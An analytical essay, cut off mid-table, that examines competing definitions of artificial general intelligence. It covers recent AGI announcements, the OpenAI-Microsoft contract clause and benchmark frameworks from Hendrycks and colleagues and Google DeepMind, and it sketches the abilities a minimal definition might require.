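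*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, describes an experiment in which people and language models judged the reliability of news sources under the same conditions. They often reached the same verdicts, but by different criteria. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models gave firm verdicts even when the uncertainty was noted in the material.

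This is a weakness in metacognition that would matter in many jobs. But the researchers found it by observing the models' behaviour, so it is a reason to examine more behaviour, not to distrust behaviour as evidence.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also accuse Chen and colleagues of weakening a term that originally required flexible competence in new situations. Early definitions varied more than that, and Gubrud's 1997 definition was already partly about doing people's jobs. Some of the models' shortcomings that Quattrociocchi and colleagues list have also shrunk. They wrote that models struggle with long tasks, but METR has since reported time horizons of up to 27 hours.

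*Turing cycles* (2026) objects to the question itself, describing human-level intelligence as "a complicated grab bag of abilities" that machines have in one sense and lack in another. It also objects to the switch from "general intelligence" to "AGI", because "AGI" brings to mind androids like C-3PO from *Star Wars* and Commander Data from *Star Trek*.

Chen and colleagues could reply that a grab bag of abilities can still be scored, as a decathlon scores ten very different events. But a decathlon's rules fix the events and the points for each, and nobody has done this for human-level intelligence, so the reply works only if models do well on any reasonable choice of tasks. Brian Leiter, a legal philosopher, suggests that deciding legal cases may be an exception. In the discussion at Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), he says law professors have found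 that models decide cases more like law students than like judges, because the models learn from written decisions and miss the unwritten reasons behind them. Better evidence could confirm or refute this claim, unlike an objection to machines in general.

### An earlier announcement

The claim that AGI had arrived was already about three years old. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig made it in 2023 about ChatGPT and its rivals, in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, while acknowledging that these systems invented court cases and got simple sums wrong.

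They argued that these models were general in five ways. The models covered any topic people had written about online, performed many kinds of task, handled images and sound as well as text, spoke dozens of languages, and could follow instructions for tasks they had never seen. The last ability mattered most, because it extended a model's range from what was in its training data to anything a user could describe. One of their examples was a request for "equiantonyms", pairs of opposites with the same number of letters, such as "black" and "white". They compared the models to ENIAC, the 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable but could run many kinds of program.

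Agüera y Arcas and Norvig required breadth at a modest level, while Chen and colleagues also required depth. Two people could agree about what every model can do and still date AGI differently, to 2023 by the first standard or a few years later by the second. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig preferred a scorecard with many dimensions to a single yes or no.

They anticipated critics like Maudlin by rejecting any requirement that a system be built in a particular way. They argued that a good test should be enough, and that people should improve a test that isn't. Maudlin's imaginary table is a counterexample in principle, since it would pass every test a person could type. But no real system is such a table, so improving the tests is still good advice.

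They also listed four reasons why people refuse to recognise AGI: distrust of the tests, loyalty to rival theories, a belief that humans are special, and worry about the economic effects. The first is a real argument. The other three might explain why some critics are biased, but they don't answer the critics' objections, and critics could just as easily point out that Agüera y Arcas works for Google.

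### The announcements of September 2026

On 3 September 2026, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters that people might one day say AGI was created around this time, perhaps with GPT-6 Astra. Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. According to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*, he added that Astra had trained on more than 100,000 units of Nvidia hardware and that another 400,000 Nvidia processors would come into use.

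Huang had already announced in March that AGI had been achieved, Kahn (2026) reported in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI'*. Between the two announcements, he called the term effectively meaningless, according to TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that 'AGI has arrived'*.

Neither man named a test in September. Brockman said the AGI era was beginning "whether you view it as this model, the last one, or the next one", according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. This is a fair way to talk about a vague boundary, since parents can say that a daughter has grown up without naming the day, but it makes the claim hard to refute. Live Science reports that Astra scored 61 on a broad index of AI performance run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That doesn't refute Brockman's claim, because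 he allowed that the last model may have been AGI too. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and one of the critics of Chen and colleagues, called Huang's statement an attempted "takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat".

The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, tried to supply the missing standard. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) assesses Astra against tests that researchers had proposed over several decades. The table below gives some of its findings, along with Marcus's estimate for a list of ten tasks that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage drew up for a bet.

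| Test | What a system must do | Evidence about Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Turing's imitation game | Converse like a person | Only from earlier GPT models |
| Lovelace test | Create something its designers can't account for | Only from earlier GPT models |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Learn unfamiliar games | 62.7% in the standard setup, 99.9% in the one that kept its reasoning |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve very hard mathematics problems | 97.6% |
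| OSWorld 2.0 | Operate a computer | 72.6% |
| AutomationBench | Complete business tasks that involve several programs | 41.4% |
| Marcus and Brundage's list | Complete at least eight of ten tasks | One or two, by Marcus's estimate |

Astra thus came close to full marks in mathematics and, in one setup, on unfamiliar games, but it was much less reliable at ordinary business tasks. Its evaluations covered reasoning, science and computer work, so they don't show whether it could pass Wozniak's coffee test or the robot and driving tests that the Society also lists.

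Some of the tests are poor guides to general intelligence. The designers of a neural network can't account for most of what it produces, so passing the Lovelace test may only show how little they understand it. Some of the bet's ten tasks require a Pulitzer-calibre book or a Nobel-calibre discovery, and a reader of Marcus and Brundage pointed out that few people could produce either. A system could therefore fail these tasks and still have the general intelligence of an ordinary adult.

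The Society also warns against crediting one system with the achievements of another. Within days of the announcements, OpenAI disclosed a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. An internal model stronger than Astra found the proof, and Astra then put it into a form that a computer could check. The claim that AI can now do mathematical research is therefore separate from the claim that Astra is an AGI.

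In ACS's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, AI researcher Toby Walsh said that the "G" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test for it. Doctors have no single test for good health either, but they can usually tell a healthy person from a sick one by measuring blood pressure, listening to the lungs and asking how the patient feels.

### AGI as a term in a contract

OpenAI had a definition, but Brockman didn't measure Astra against it. The company's 2018 charter requires an AGI to outperform humans at most economically valuable work. To apply this definition, someone has to decide which humans to compare with and whether "most" refers to tasks, hours or wages.

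The definition also depends on the economy of the day. Roughly three-quarters of American workers farmed in 1800, so a robot that could only farm would have outperformed humans at most economically valuable work. It would fall far short today, when fewer than 2% of workers farm. The definition also leaves out unpaid work, such as raising one's own children.

Economic results are an equally uncertain sign of ability. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years. They take such figures as evidence that current systems lack general intelligence. But factories took decades to reorganise around the electric motor, and firms may also take years to make good use of a very capable AI system.

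OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft gave the term "AGI" financial consequences. When Microsoft invested in 2019, its rights covered only technology short of AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when AGI had arrived. The Information reported in December 2024 that the companies had since privately agreed that OpenAI would reach AGI when its systems could generate the maximum profits it owed its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

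Profit is a poor guide to generality, though it is easier to count than intelligence. A narrow program that chose advertisements could earn $100 billion, while a general one might earn nothing if its developer gave it away or if equally good rivals drove the price down. Chen and colleagues similarly describe profitability as a possible result of intelligence, not part of it. The standard was also hard to check, because accountants can add up what a system has earned but not what it is capable of earning.

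The two companies also had opposing interests, since OpenAI stood to gain if AGI arrived early and Microsoft if it arrived late. In October 2025 they agreed that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, which would end OpenAI's payments to Microsoft. In February 2026 they announced that the definition and the process were unchanged, as the software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted.

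Two months later they removed the condition. Under the terms that Microsoft (2026) published on 27 April, OpenAI will pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. Willison and the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2026) both took the phrase about technology progress to mean the end of the AGI clause.

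OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership* lists "greater predictability" as a benefit of the change. The companies had relied on a board, then a sum of money, then a panel of experts, and finally a date. By September, Brockman could welcome the AGI era without changing what OpenAI owed Microsoft. Roytburg's *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (2026) reports that investors were also indifferent.

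### Empty, or only vague?

One explanation for all this is that the concept was empty from the start. IEEE Spectrum's *Will we know artificial general intelligence when we see it?* describes a panel at which one speaker thought AGI might never happen and another thought it already had. A commenter on Leiter Reports compares "human intelligence" to Wittgenstein's example, "game", a word that people use easily but can't define. If aliens arrived whose favourite pastime was staring at a rock, some people would call this a game and others wouldn't, and the commenter thinks they would do better to invent a new category.

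Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, has a different explanation. He says a vague destination raises questions only once you are near it. Someone driving from Marseille to Paris doesn't need to know exactly where Paris begins until they reach the suburbs, because before then they plainly haven't arrived.

The contract fits Irving's explanation well. In 2019 the companies could leave the decision to OpenAI's board because AGI seemed far away. As the models improved, they needed a more definite standard and then a neutral judge, and they eventually found it easier to drop the term.

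The history of public claims also suggests that "AGI" has some meaning. Deep Blue and AlphaGo were famous, and their owners had good reason to boast, but hardly anyone called them AGI. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig list both as narrow systems. If the term meant nothing, people could have applied it as easily to a chess computer in 1997 as to a language model in 2023. Commercial interest may explain Huang's announcement, but not why such announcements came only after systems had become much broader.

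But Irving's comparison leaves out part of the problem, because Paris is one place. People who talk about AGI are more like travellers who set out together for Springfield, a name that dozens of American towns share, and find out only near the end that some of them meant Illinois and others Massachusetts. Chen and colleagues and their critics have reached that point in their dispute over the child who learns from so little data. More test results won't settle it until both sides say whether they mean breadth or adaptability.

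### Whether AGI should be the goal

Someone can accept that the term "AGI" has a meaning and still think AGI is a bad goal. Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argued this in a 2025 paper urging researchers to stop treating AGI as the "north-star goal" of their field. The traps they describe include using a shared word that can hide disagreement about what people want, as it did for Microsoft and OpenAI, and adopting a goal because of incentives or luck rather than its merits.

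Another trap Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe is "generality debt", in which developers rely on a system's flexibility to put off difficult decisions. For example, a hospital might buy a general assistant before anyone has decided whether it should draft letters or help diagnose patients, so nobody has tested it properly for either. They recommend that researchers pursue many specific goals and involve more kinds of people in choosing them.

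Ben Recht, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Science News (*As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*) that the focus on imminent AGI could obscure the effects AI is already having. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* criticizes people for presenting AGI as the next step for language models with little more than speculation about how big that step is.

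These are good reasons for a hospital, a government or a research funder to say exactly what it wants, but weaker reasons for developers to avoid building general systems. Part of a general system's value is that people can use it for things its designers never thought of, which a list of specific goals would miss.

That isn't a reason to drop the word "AGI" either. Several of the largest AI companies are trying to build AGI, and people who want to regulate or oppose the attempt need a name for it. LeCun and his colleagues have proposed another name, but a contract that used it would still have to specify who decides when a system qualifies.

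## Published definitions modelled on an adult human

Deciding whether a system is an AGI requires knowing whom to compare it with, on which tasks, and how well it must perform. Three recent proposals use an adult human as the standard. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, made one in an interview. Dan Hendrycks and 32 co-authors published another in October 2025, and a Google DeepMind team that included Legg published the third in March 2026.

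### A test suite and months of searching

Shane Legg describes a scale that runs from "minimal AGI" through "full AGI" to artificial superintelligence. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, a minimal AGI is an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. A full AGI can do everything human minds can, including rare achievements such as developing a new scientific theory or composing a symphony. Most adults have never done either, so an AI system could fail at both and still be a minimal AGI. Legg put the chance of minimal AGI by 2028 at 50 per cent and expected full AGI three to six years later.

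To check for minimal AGI, Legg would first give a system a comprehensive suite of tests of typical human tasks. If it passed them all, teams of people would spend months looking for weaknesses, with access to every detail of the system. If they found none, Legg would accept the system as a minimal AGI.

The search matters because any suite is a sample of what people do, and a developer can train a system on tasks like the ones in it. If a system passes 3,000 varied tasks chosen at random, testers can be 95 per cent confident that it fails at fewer than about one such task in 1,000. Testers who know how the system works can do better than choosing at random by concentrating on its likely weak points.

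However, no person could pass this test if it were applied literally. People misjudge the length of lines in optical illusions and remember events that never happened, and a determined team would soon find such weaknesses in anybody. A failure should therefore count only if most people would have succeeded. The result also depends on the team, since a small or unimaginative one will find fewer weaknesses.

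DeepMind is already running a small search of this kind. On 24 November 2026 it released a benchmark of 544 everyday questions to test whether models answer simple questions correctly every time, as Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*. Even a model with a 99 per cent chance of getting each question right would get all 544 right less than half of one per cent of the time. DeepMind is also offering the public $50,000 in prizes for finding tasks that the leading models still fail. The contest lasts three weeks, much less than the months Legg has in mind.

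### A well-educated adult, in ten parts

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and his co-authors define AGI as an AI system that at least equals a well-educated adult in the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. They adapted ten abilities from CHC theory, which psychologists derived from people's test scores. One of the co-authors, the psychologist Kevin McGrew, helped to develop the theory. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reproduces McGrew's longer list of 16 abilities, which includes smell, touch and bodily movement. Hendrycks and colleagues left out physical skills because they wanted to measure the mind, not the quality of its sensors or limbs.

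"A Definition of AGI" assigns 10 points to each of ten cognitive abilities and counts a system with all 100 points as an AGI. It scores two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a long document | 6 | 10 |
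| Mathematics | Solve a competition problem in algebra | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Find the rule behind an unfamiliar pattern | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a short list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | Recall a phone number from an earlier session | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | List uses for a pencil in a minute | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the path through a maze | 0 | 4 |
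| Auditory processing | Write down a recorded talk | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy out as much of a passage as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 scored 29 out of 30 on general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics. It scored 28 out of 70 on everything else, for a total of 57.

On-the-spot reasoning shows how the marking works. It has five parts, each with its own tests and pass marks.

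| Part | Points available | Test | Pass mark | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | 2 | Logic puzzles in words | 86% | 2 |
| Induction | 4 | Raven's matrices, once in words and once in pictures | For each version, 1 point from the 50th percentile of people and 2 from the 90th | 2 |
| Theory of mind | 2 | Two sets of questions about what other people know or believe | 87.5% and 85.4% | 2 |
| Planning | 1 | Two sets of planning problems, such as scheduling a trip | 90% on both | 1 |
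| Adaptation | 1 | Wisconsin Card Sorting Test | Fewer than 15 errors | 0 |

In Raven's matrices, a person works out which shape completes a pattern. In the card-sorting test, a person works out whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number, and is told only "right" or "wrong". The rule then changes without warning, and the person has to find the new one. A typical theory-of-mind question is whether a shopper who picks up a sealed can of crisps is likely to know that the crisps inside are mouldy.

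Hendrycks and colleagues don't treat a pass mark as sufficient by itself. They want evaluators to check for memorised answers, for example by rewording the questions, and to use better tests as they appear. Anyone can grade a system, so two careful graders may give it different scores.

GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories because it couldn't carry new information from one session to another. The tests for this ability take place in a new session, most of them after the equivalent of 48 hours or a week of other experience. The system might have to recall the hobbies of several fictional people, retell a 3,000-word story, or keep using a punctuation style that the user asked for a week earlier.

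In August 2026, the website of *A Definition of AGI* still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, published in November, took its scores from the 2025 table. In *Do we already have AGI?*, the writer Benjamin Todd expected GPT-5.4 to beat GPT-5, especially on memory, if it ran in software that let it work as an agent, but he doubted that it would reach 100.

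GPT-6 Astra would probably earn the one point out of 100 that Hendrycks and colleagues give for adaptation. They relate adaptation to ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar games on which Astra scored close to full marks. Someone who shares Chollet's view that intelligence is efficiency in learning new skills would give adaptation far more weight.

A typical well-educated adult would score below 100, so GPT-5's score of 57 doesn't mean that it is 57 per cent as capable as such an adult. Someone of exactly average ability at Raven's matrices would get two of the four points for induction. One memory test requires recalling at least 90 per cent of a set of 10 to 20 words after 48 hours, and most people forget more than half of a 20-word list almost immediately after hearing it. Three points are for generating images and short videos, which hardly anyone can do without tools. Hendrycks and colleagues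 acknowledge that 100 represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything tested.

### Percentiles among ordinary adults

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, from Google DeepMind, criticises earlier proposals for lacking robust comparisons with people. In its framework, a large sample of people takes the same tests as the AI system.

Its forerunner, *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Legg and others, 2023), graded systems by both performance and generality. As Todd explains, it compared them with skilled adults. A "competent" AGI would match the 50th percentile of skilled people across a wide range of non-physical tasks, and an "expert" AGI the 90th. Todd thinks this is the right comparison because employers hire specialists, not people picked at random.

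The 2026 framework uses a broader group, a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, equivalent to an American high-school diploma. The researchers wanted to cover the full range of human ability while including knowledge that people usually acquire through school and adult life.

They list eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. Executive functions include planning, resisting impulses and switching between approaches. Two composite faculties, problem solving and social cognition, each combine several of the basic ones.

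This list differs from the ten abilities in *A Definition of AGI* in ways that would change a system's result. Hendrycks and colleagues give speed 10 points, but the DeepMind researchers would measure it separately, partly because it depends on hardware and network connections. The DeepMind researchers also include control of a body or robot under generation, and treat attention and metacognition as separate faculties.

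The evaluation has three steps:

1. The system takes a wide range of tests for each faculty. The questions should be private, and an independent organisation should check both the tests and the results.
2. The people in the sample take the same tests, with the same instructions and tools.
3. The researchers work out what percentage of the people the system beat in each faculty. If it did better on memory than 640 people out of 1,000, it is at the 64th percentile for memory.

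The researchers also recommend reporting how uncertain each result is, since the same AI system can do a task well on one attempt and badly on the next.

The researchers interpret a score below the human median in any faculty as a significant weakness. A system above the median in all ten is likely to do well in many real situations, and one at the 99th percentile in all ten matches almost anyone in the sample. Even that would not show that the system is a full AGI by Legg's definition, because a sample of a thousand adults probably contains nobody who has developed a major scientific theory. They warn that no practical sample covers everything people can do.

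*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* illustrates these profiles with three hypothetical systems, because good tests for several faculties did not yet exist. In March 2026, DeepMind and the data-science platform Kaggle announced a competition, with $200,000 in prizes, to create tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

One winner in the executive functions category was Turn Bench, a set of simple games. Its co-creator, zxsimon, describes them in the blog post *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*. In one type of game, the player can gather resources every turn or spend several turns building a farm that produces them automatically. The goal changes partway through. In one game, a Claude Haiku model wrote that starting the farm had been a critical mistake because it could no longer finish in time, but then kept building it.

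In the other type, the player must work out which of its creatures are strong against which opponents. The model Qwen3-30B found an ideal match on its third turn but kept testing the others until about turn 13, when the strengths reversed. Five people who tried Turn Bench found it trivial. That suggests the games expose a real weakness, but five people are far too few to establish percentiles.

GAUGE, a test of metacognition, won one of the four grand prizes, according to *Eros GenAI Researchers Win Grand Prize* (2026), a press release from its creators' employer, Eros Innovation. The researchers gave eight models questions on mathematics, logic and facts, then measured how accurately each model judged its own confidence and whether it declined to answer when unsure. These two winners help fill gaps in the set of tests, but DeepMind's framework still needs a large human sample before anyone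 can use it to place a system.

### Adding scores or requiring every ability

*A Definition of AGI* gives each of ten abilities a score out of ten. A system with full marks on nine abilities and zero on the tenth scores 90 in total, and so does a system with nine points on every ability. The first system fails any rule that requires it to reach the human median in every ability, while the second may well pass.

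Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system that scores 90 but has no long-term memory would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total. The case of Henry Molaison, an amnesia patient with an above-average IQ, shows how serious such a gap can be.

The total is misleading only as a measure of progress. A system has to score 100 to count as an AGI, which takes full marks on everything, so this definition also requires every ability. The two proposals differ in how much of each ability they require and in what they report about systems that fall short.

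Multiplication is a possible compromise. If each ability is scored from 0 to 1, the ten scores can be multiplied together and the tenth root taken:

combined score = (s₁ × s₂ × … × s₁₀)^(1/10)

Under a geometric mean, nine scores of 1 and one of 0 give 0, while nine scores of 1 and one of 0.5 give 0.93. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power, and multiplying the scores fits that comparison better than adding them.

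Reaching the median in every ability is much harder than being average overall. In a simple model, each person gets eleven independent random numbers from the same distribution, and their score on each of ten abilities is a different one of the first ten numbers minus the eleventh. Any two scores then correlate at 0.5, about the same as two mental tests do in real people. A person is above the median on all ten abilities only if their eleventh number is the smallest. The chance of that is 1 in 11, so about 9 per cent of people would pass.

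The share of people who pass also depends on how many abilities are on the list. Under the same model, 1 person in 21 would pass if researchers split the ten abilities into 20, and 1 in 5 would pass if they merged them into four. A rule that requires every ability therefore still depends on what researchers count as one ability. It also depends on how they combine the tests within each ability, which DeepMind's researchers leave open.

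*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* describes a system above the median in all ten faculties as matching at least half of the human sample. This is true of each faculty separately, but a system just above every median would match or beat only about one person in 11 in all ten, because most people score above the median in at least one.

A person blind from birth would do very badly on tests of visual processing, but nobody concludes that blind people lack general intelligence. So falling short in one ability can't show that a system lacks general intelligence. It does show that the system can't do everything a typical adult can, which people usually want to know before they rely on it in place of a person.

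### Why ten points each?

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection that no weighting of tasks is more correct than any other applies to the equal weights in *A Definition of AGI*. If knowledge, literacy and mathematics were worth 20 points each and the other seven abilities shared the remaining 40, GPT-5 would score 74 instead of 57. If storing long-term memories were worth 30 points and the other nine abilities shared the remaining 70, it would score 44.

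Hendrycks and colleagues reply that equal weights reflect their uncertainty about which abilities matter most in a machine. They agree that other weights could be reasonable. In people, on-the-spot reasoning strongly predicts performance on other mental tasks, so it might deserve extra weight, but the researchers see no guarantee that this holds for AI.

That is a good reason not to copy the weights from human data, though it doesn't show that ten points for each ability is correct. The exact total therefore means little, but some comparisons hold under any weights. GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 on all ten abilities and better on seven, so its total would be at least as high.

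### Memory in the model or in a notebook

The proposals also differ on what a system may use during a test.

| | Legg's minimal AGI | *A Definition of AGI* | *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference adult | Most people | A highly proficient, well-educated adult | A representative sample with at least secondary education |
| What it covers | Typical cognitive tasks, with no fixed list | Ten abilities, without physical skills | Eight basic and two composite faculties, including control of a body |
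| Tools | No stated rule | Off for many tests, including memory, but search allowed for current affairs | Whatever is built into the system, with the same tools for people |
| Combining results | Any weakness the searchers find counts against it | Ten scores added together, with 100 required | A percentile for each faculty, with no total |

If an assistant saves notes about each conversation in a built-in file and reads them before the next one, the notes count as memory under DeepMind's approach because the file is part of the system. DeepMind's researchers say they care about how well a system keeps track of information, not how it does so.

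Hendrycks and colleagues are more suspicious of such workarounds, which they call "capability contortions", in which a strength in one area hides a weakness in another. Their examples are models that make up for poor memory by rereading huge amounts of text, and models that look up facts because they can't reliably recall them. They argue that rereading takes a lot of computation and fails on tasks that last days or weeks. They suggest that real long-term memory might come from a module that keeps adjusting the model as it gains experience.

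If rereading notes does fail, a long enough test will reveal it, so there is no need to ban the method in advance. If the assistant still does well after weeks of work, its notes serve the same purpose as a memory. People also depend on diaries and calendars. But banning tools is reasonable when the aim is to find which component is weak, as a doctor might ask a patient to walk without a stick.

The DeepMind researchers admit that their approach causes difficulties. For example, if a system can search the internet during a history test, the test no longer measures what the system remembers. They recommend deciding test by test which tools to allow, and giving human participants the same ones.

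### Human tests and machine minds

*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) raises another criticism, that a machine's score on a psychological test can accurately record what it did without measuring the ability that the test measures in people. Researchers have to check separately, among AI systems, that the questions still mean the same thing and that the scores predict what they are supposed to. The paper cites a case in which fairly consistent tests still ranked AI systems in the wrong order.

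For example, a person who repeats a short list of words has to hold it in mind, and the length of list they can manage gives some indication of how well they will follow a complicated argument. A language model still has the list in its input and can copy it. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both got full marks for working memory in text, but GPT-4 was much worse than GPT-5 at reading long documents, so the same score evidently didn't imply the same ability to handle information.

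The structure of CHC theory may not apply to language models either. When Ilić and Gignac analysed hundreds of models, the scores did not form the broad abilities that the theory describes in people. zxsimon doubts that a language model's skills should be called "cognitive abilities" at all, since the term refers to skills of a mind. He also points out that decades of research link people's test scores to success at work, but there is little comparable evidence for language models.

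Defenders of the proposals can partly answer this by arguing that a list of abilities can be a useful checklist even if its categories do not match anything inside the machine. A driving test, for example, covers parking and hill starts without assuming that drivers have a separate faculty for parking. If a system can't remember last week's instructions, that is a problem whatever the cause. The DeepMind researchers describe their list as a starting point, expect AI systems to have abilities that it omits, and call for studies of how each faculty relates to practical work.

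This answer supports using the scores to record what a system can and can't do on the tests, but not to predict what it will do elsewhere. Todd suspects that even a score of 100 in *A Definition of AGI* would not be enough for AGI, because some abilities are hard to turn into a benchmark. Legg's search for failures addresses that worry better than either list, because the searchers can try tasks that nobody thought to include.

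### Acting without being asked

A system could score 100 in *A Definition of AGI* by answering questions and following instructions. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) praises the definition for specifying exactly which adult it uses as a benchmark, but notes that it leaves out autonomous agency, the ability to pursue goals independently. It also objects that the definition does not specify whether performing well when prompted is enough. Two people could therefore agree on every score and still disagree about whether the system is an AGI.

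The omission has practical consequences. Todd wrote in early 2026 that he thought AI systems were worse than almost everyone at managing anything that took more than a couple of days, such as organising a contractor to redecorate a bathroom. That job requires noticing that the tiles haven't arrived and ringing the supplier without being told.

Hendrycks and colleagues can reply that they have other names for more independent systems. They call an AI "self-sustaining" if it can operate indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence, and they say such a system could arrive before or after AGI. Separating the two seems sensible, since defending one's own existence isn't a test of intelligence. Their memory tests also require a little initiative, because the system has to apply a user's preferences without a reminder.

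The DeepMind researchers count planning and goal-directed behaviour as executive functions, and Turn Bench tests whether a model will change its plan when the goal changes. They treat a system's tendencies, such as its willingness to take risks, as something to measure separately from its abilities.

Neither list requires a system to choose its own goals, but neither does redecorating a bathroom, since the homeowner has already chosen the goal. The job does require working for weeks with little supervision, which testers could measure by recording how often a person had to step in.

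## What a minimal definition would include

According to Scientific American, the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted in 1970 that machines would "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke ...". Plenty of healthy adults have never greased a car or read Shakespeare, but most of them could learn to. So a minimal definition of general intelligence should list the abilities that let an ordinary adult learn such different tasks, not the tasks themselves.

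### Healthy, adult and well-educated

The phrase "healthy adult" specifies whose performance sets the scale. It excludes people whose abilities are still developing and people with an illness or injury that impairs their thinking, but it doesn't exclude adults for being blind or deaf. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) points out that a sample of the whole population would include babies and people with age-related cognitive decline. AI might match such a sample more easily than one of educated, healthy people.

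People outside the reference group can still have general intelligence. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* compares human data to the metre and the degree Celsius, which only fix a scale. The Celsius scale was built around the freezing and boiling points of water, but it can also measure the temperature of milk. Researchers can likewise build a scale from healthy adults and then place a child, a person with dementia or a machine on it.

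"Well-educated" sets a much higher standard. *A Definition of AGI* includes questions about the shape of a sulphur tetrafluoride molecule, the role of Iran's Guardian Council, and contrapposto, a relaxed standing pose in ancient sculpture. A woman who never went to school would fail nearly all of these. If she couldn't read, she would also lose the ten points for reading and writing, and most of the ten for mathematics, which covers calculus. Yet she might run a farm, speak three languages and settle her neighbours' quarrels. The higher standard makes sense for judging whether a system is ready for office work, but it measures schooling as well as general intelligence.

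### Seven abilities

The system should be able to understand people and make itself understood in at least one medium. A blind adult who speaks, a deaf adult who signs, and Helen Keller, who was blind and deaf and communicated by touch, all meet this requirement. People who can't read and AI systems that use only text can meet it too, but a calculator or a chess engine can't. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* likewise calls for mastery of at least one language, and adds that a system that receives text directly should understand it at least as well as a person reading it.

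The ability to work out unfamiliar problems is closest to what most people mean by intelligence. *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks*, a forum post, and the discussion below it cite the AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes, who identifies AGI by its ability to work out how to do things it couldn't do before, rather than by having many skills already. The definition also has to specify problems of many kinds, because a chess engine constantly handles positions that nobody has played before, but only in chess. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, describes human problem-solving as immensely more general than Deep Blue's, while acknowledging that people can't match the best chess programs.

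An adult can also learn a new skill and still have it a month later. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, many current systems learn only during training or from the context they are given, and robust adaptation would require them to retain what they learn. This requirement excludes an assistant that must relearn the same office procedure every morning. People with dense amnesia meet only part of it. Henry Molaison, for example, retained the skill of tracing a star while looking in a mirror but hardly any new facts.

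Ordinary adults complete tasks that take days or weeks, such as moving house or bringing in a harvest. Task length can mean hours of work or calendar time. METR's time horizons measure hours of work, so completing a 27-hour programming task doesn't show that a model would remember to ring a supplier about missing tiles two weeks later. A bright eight-year-old can spend a weekend building a model castle but couldn't organise the family's move.

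A minimal definition would include common sense but not specialist knowledge. Common sense includes knowing what happens to a dropped bottle, roughly how long rice takes to cook, and why people lock their doors. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* separates this kind of knowledge, about causes, time, space and physical objects, from specialist knowledge of subjects such as law and medicine. The woman who never went to school has plenty of common sense, and a bright eight-year-old has most of it.

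Social ability is harder to specify. The DeepMind researchers include reading faces and tone of voice, working out what others believe, cooperating and negotiating. They also include persuasion and deception, while noting that both could count as harmful. A blind person can't read faces, and many autistic adults find unspoken cues difficult, so a minimal definition should be based on results. The system should be able to cooperate, explain what it is doing, and notice when someone has misunderstood.

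Finally, an adult knows roughly what she doesn't know. A commenter at Daily Nous writes that a philosophy professor could say in advance where her answers are likely to be weak, and bets that these warnings would match her actual mistakes, whereas a language model's mistakes are unpredictable. The bet is plausible, but people are often overconfident too, so a definition can require only rough self-knowledge. That still excludes a system that accepts every job with equal confidence, including those it always fails.

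### The hard cases

Adults who are blind, deaf or never went to school have all seven abilities, while a pocket calculator has none. The other cases are mixed.

| Ability | Adult with dense amnesia | Bright eight-year-old | Chess engine | Leading AI models, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communicating | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Working out unfamiliar problems | Yes | Yes | Only in chess | Yes, in games, mathematics and computer work |
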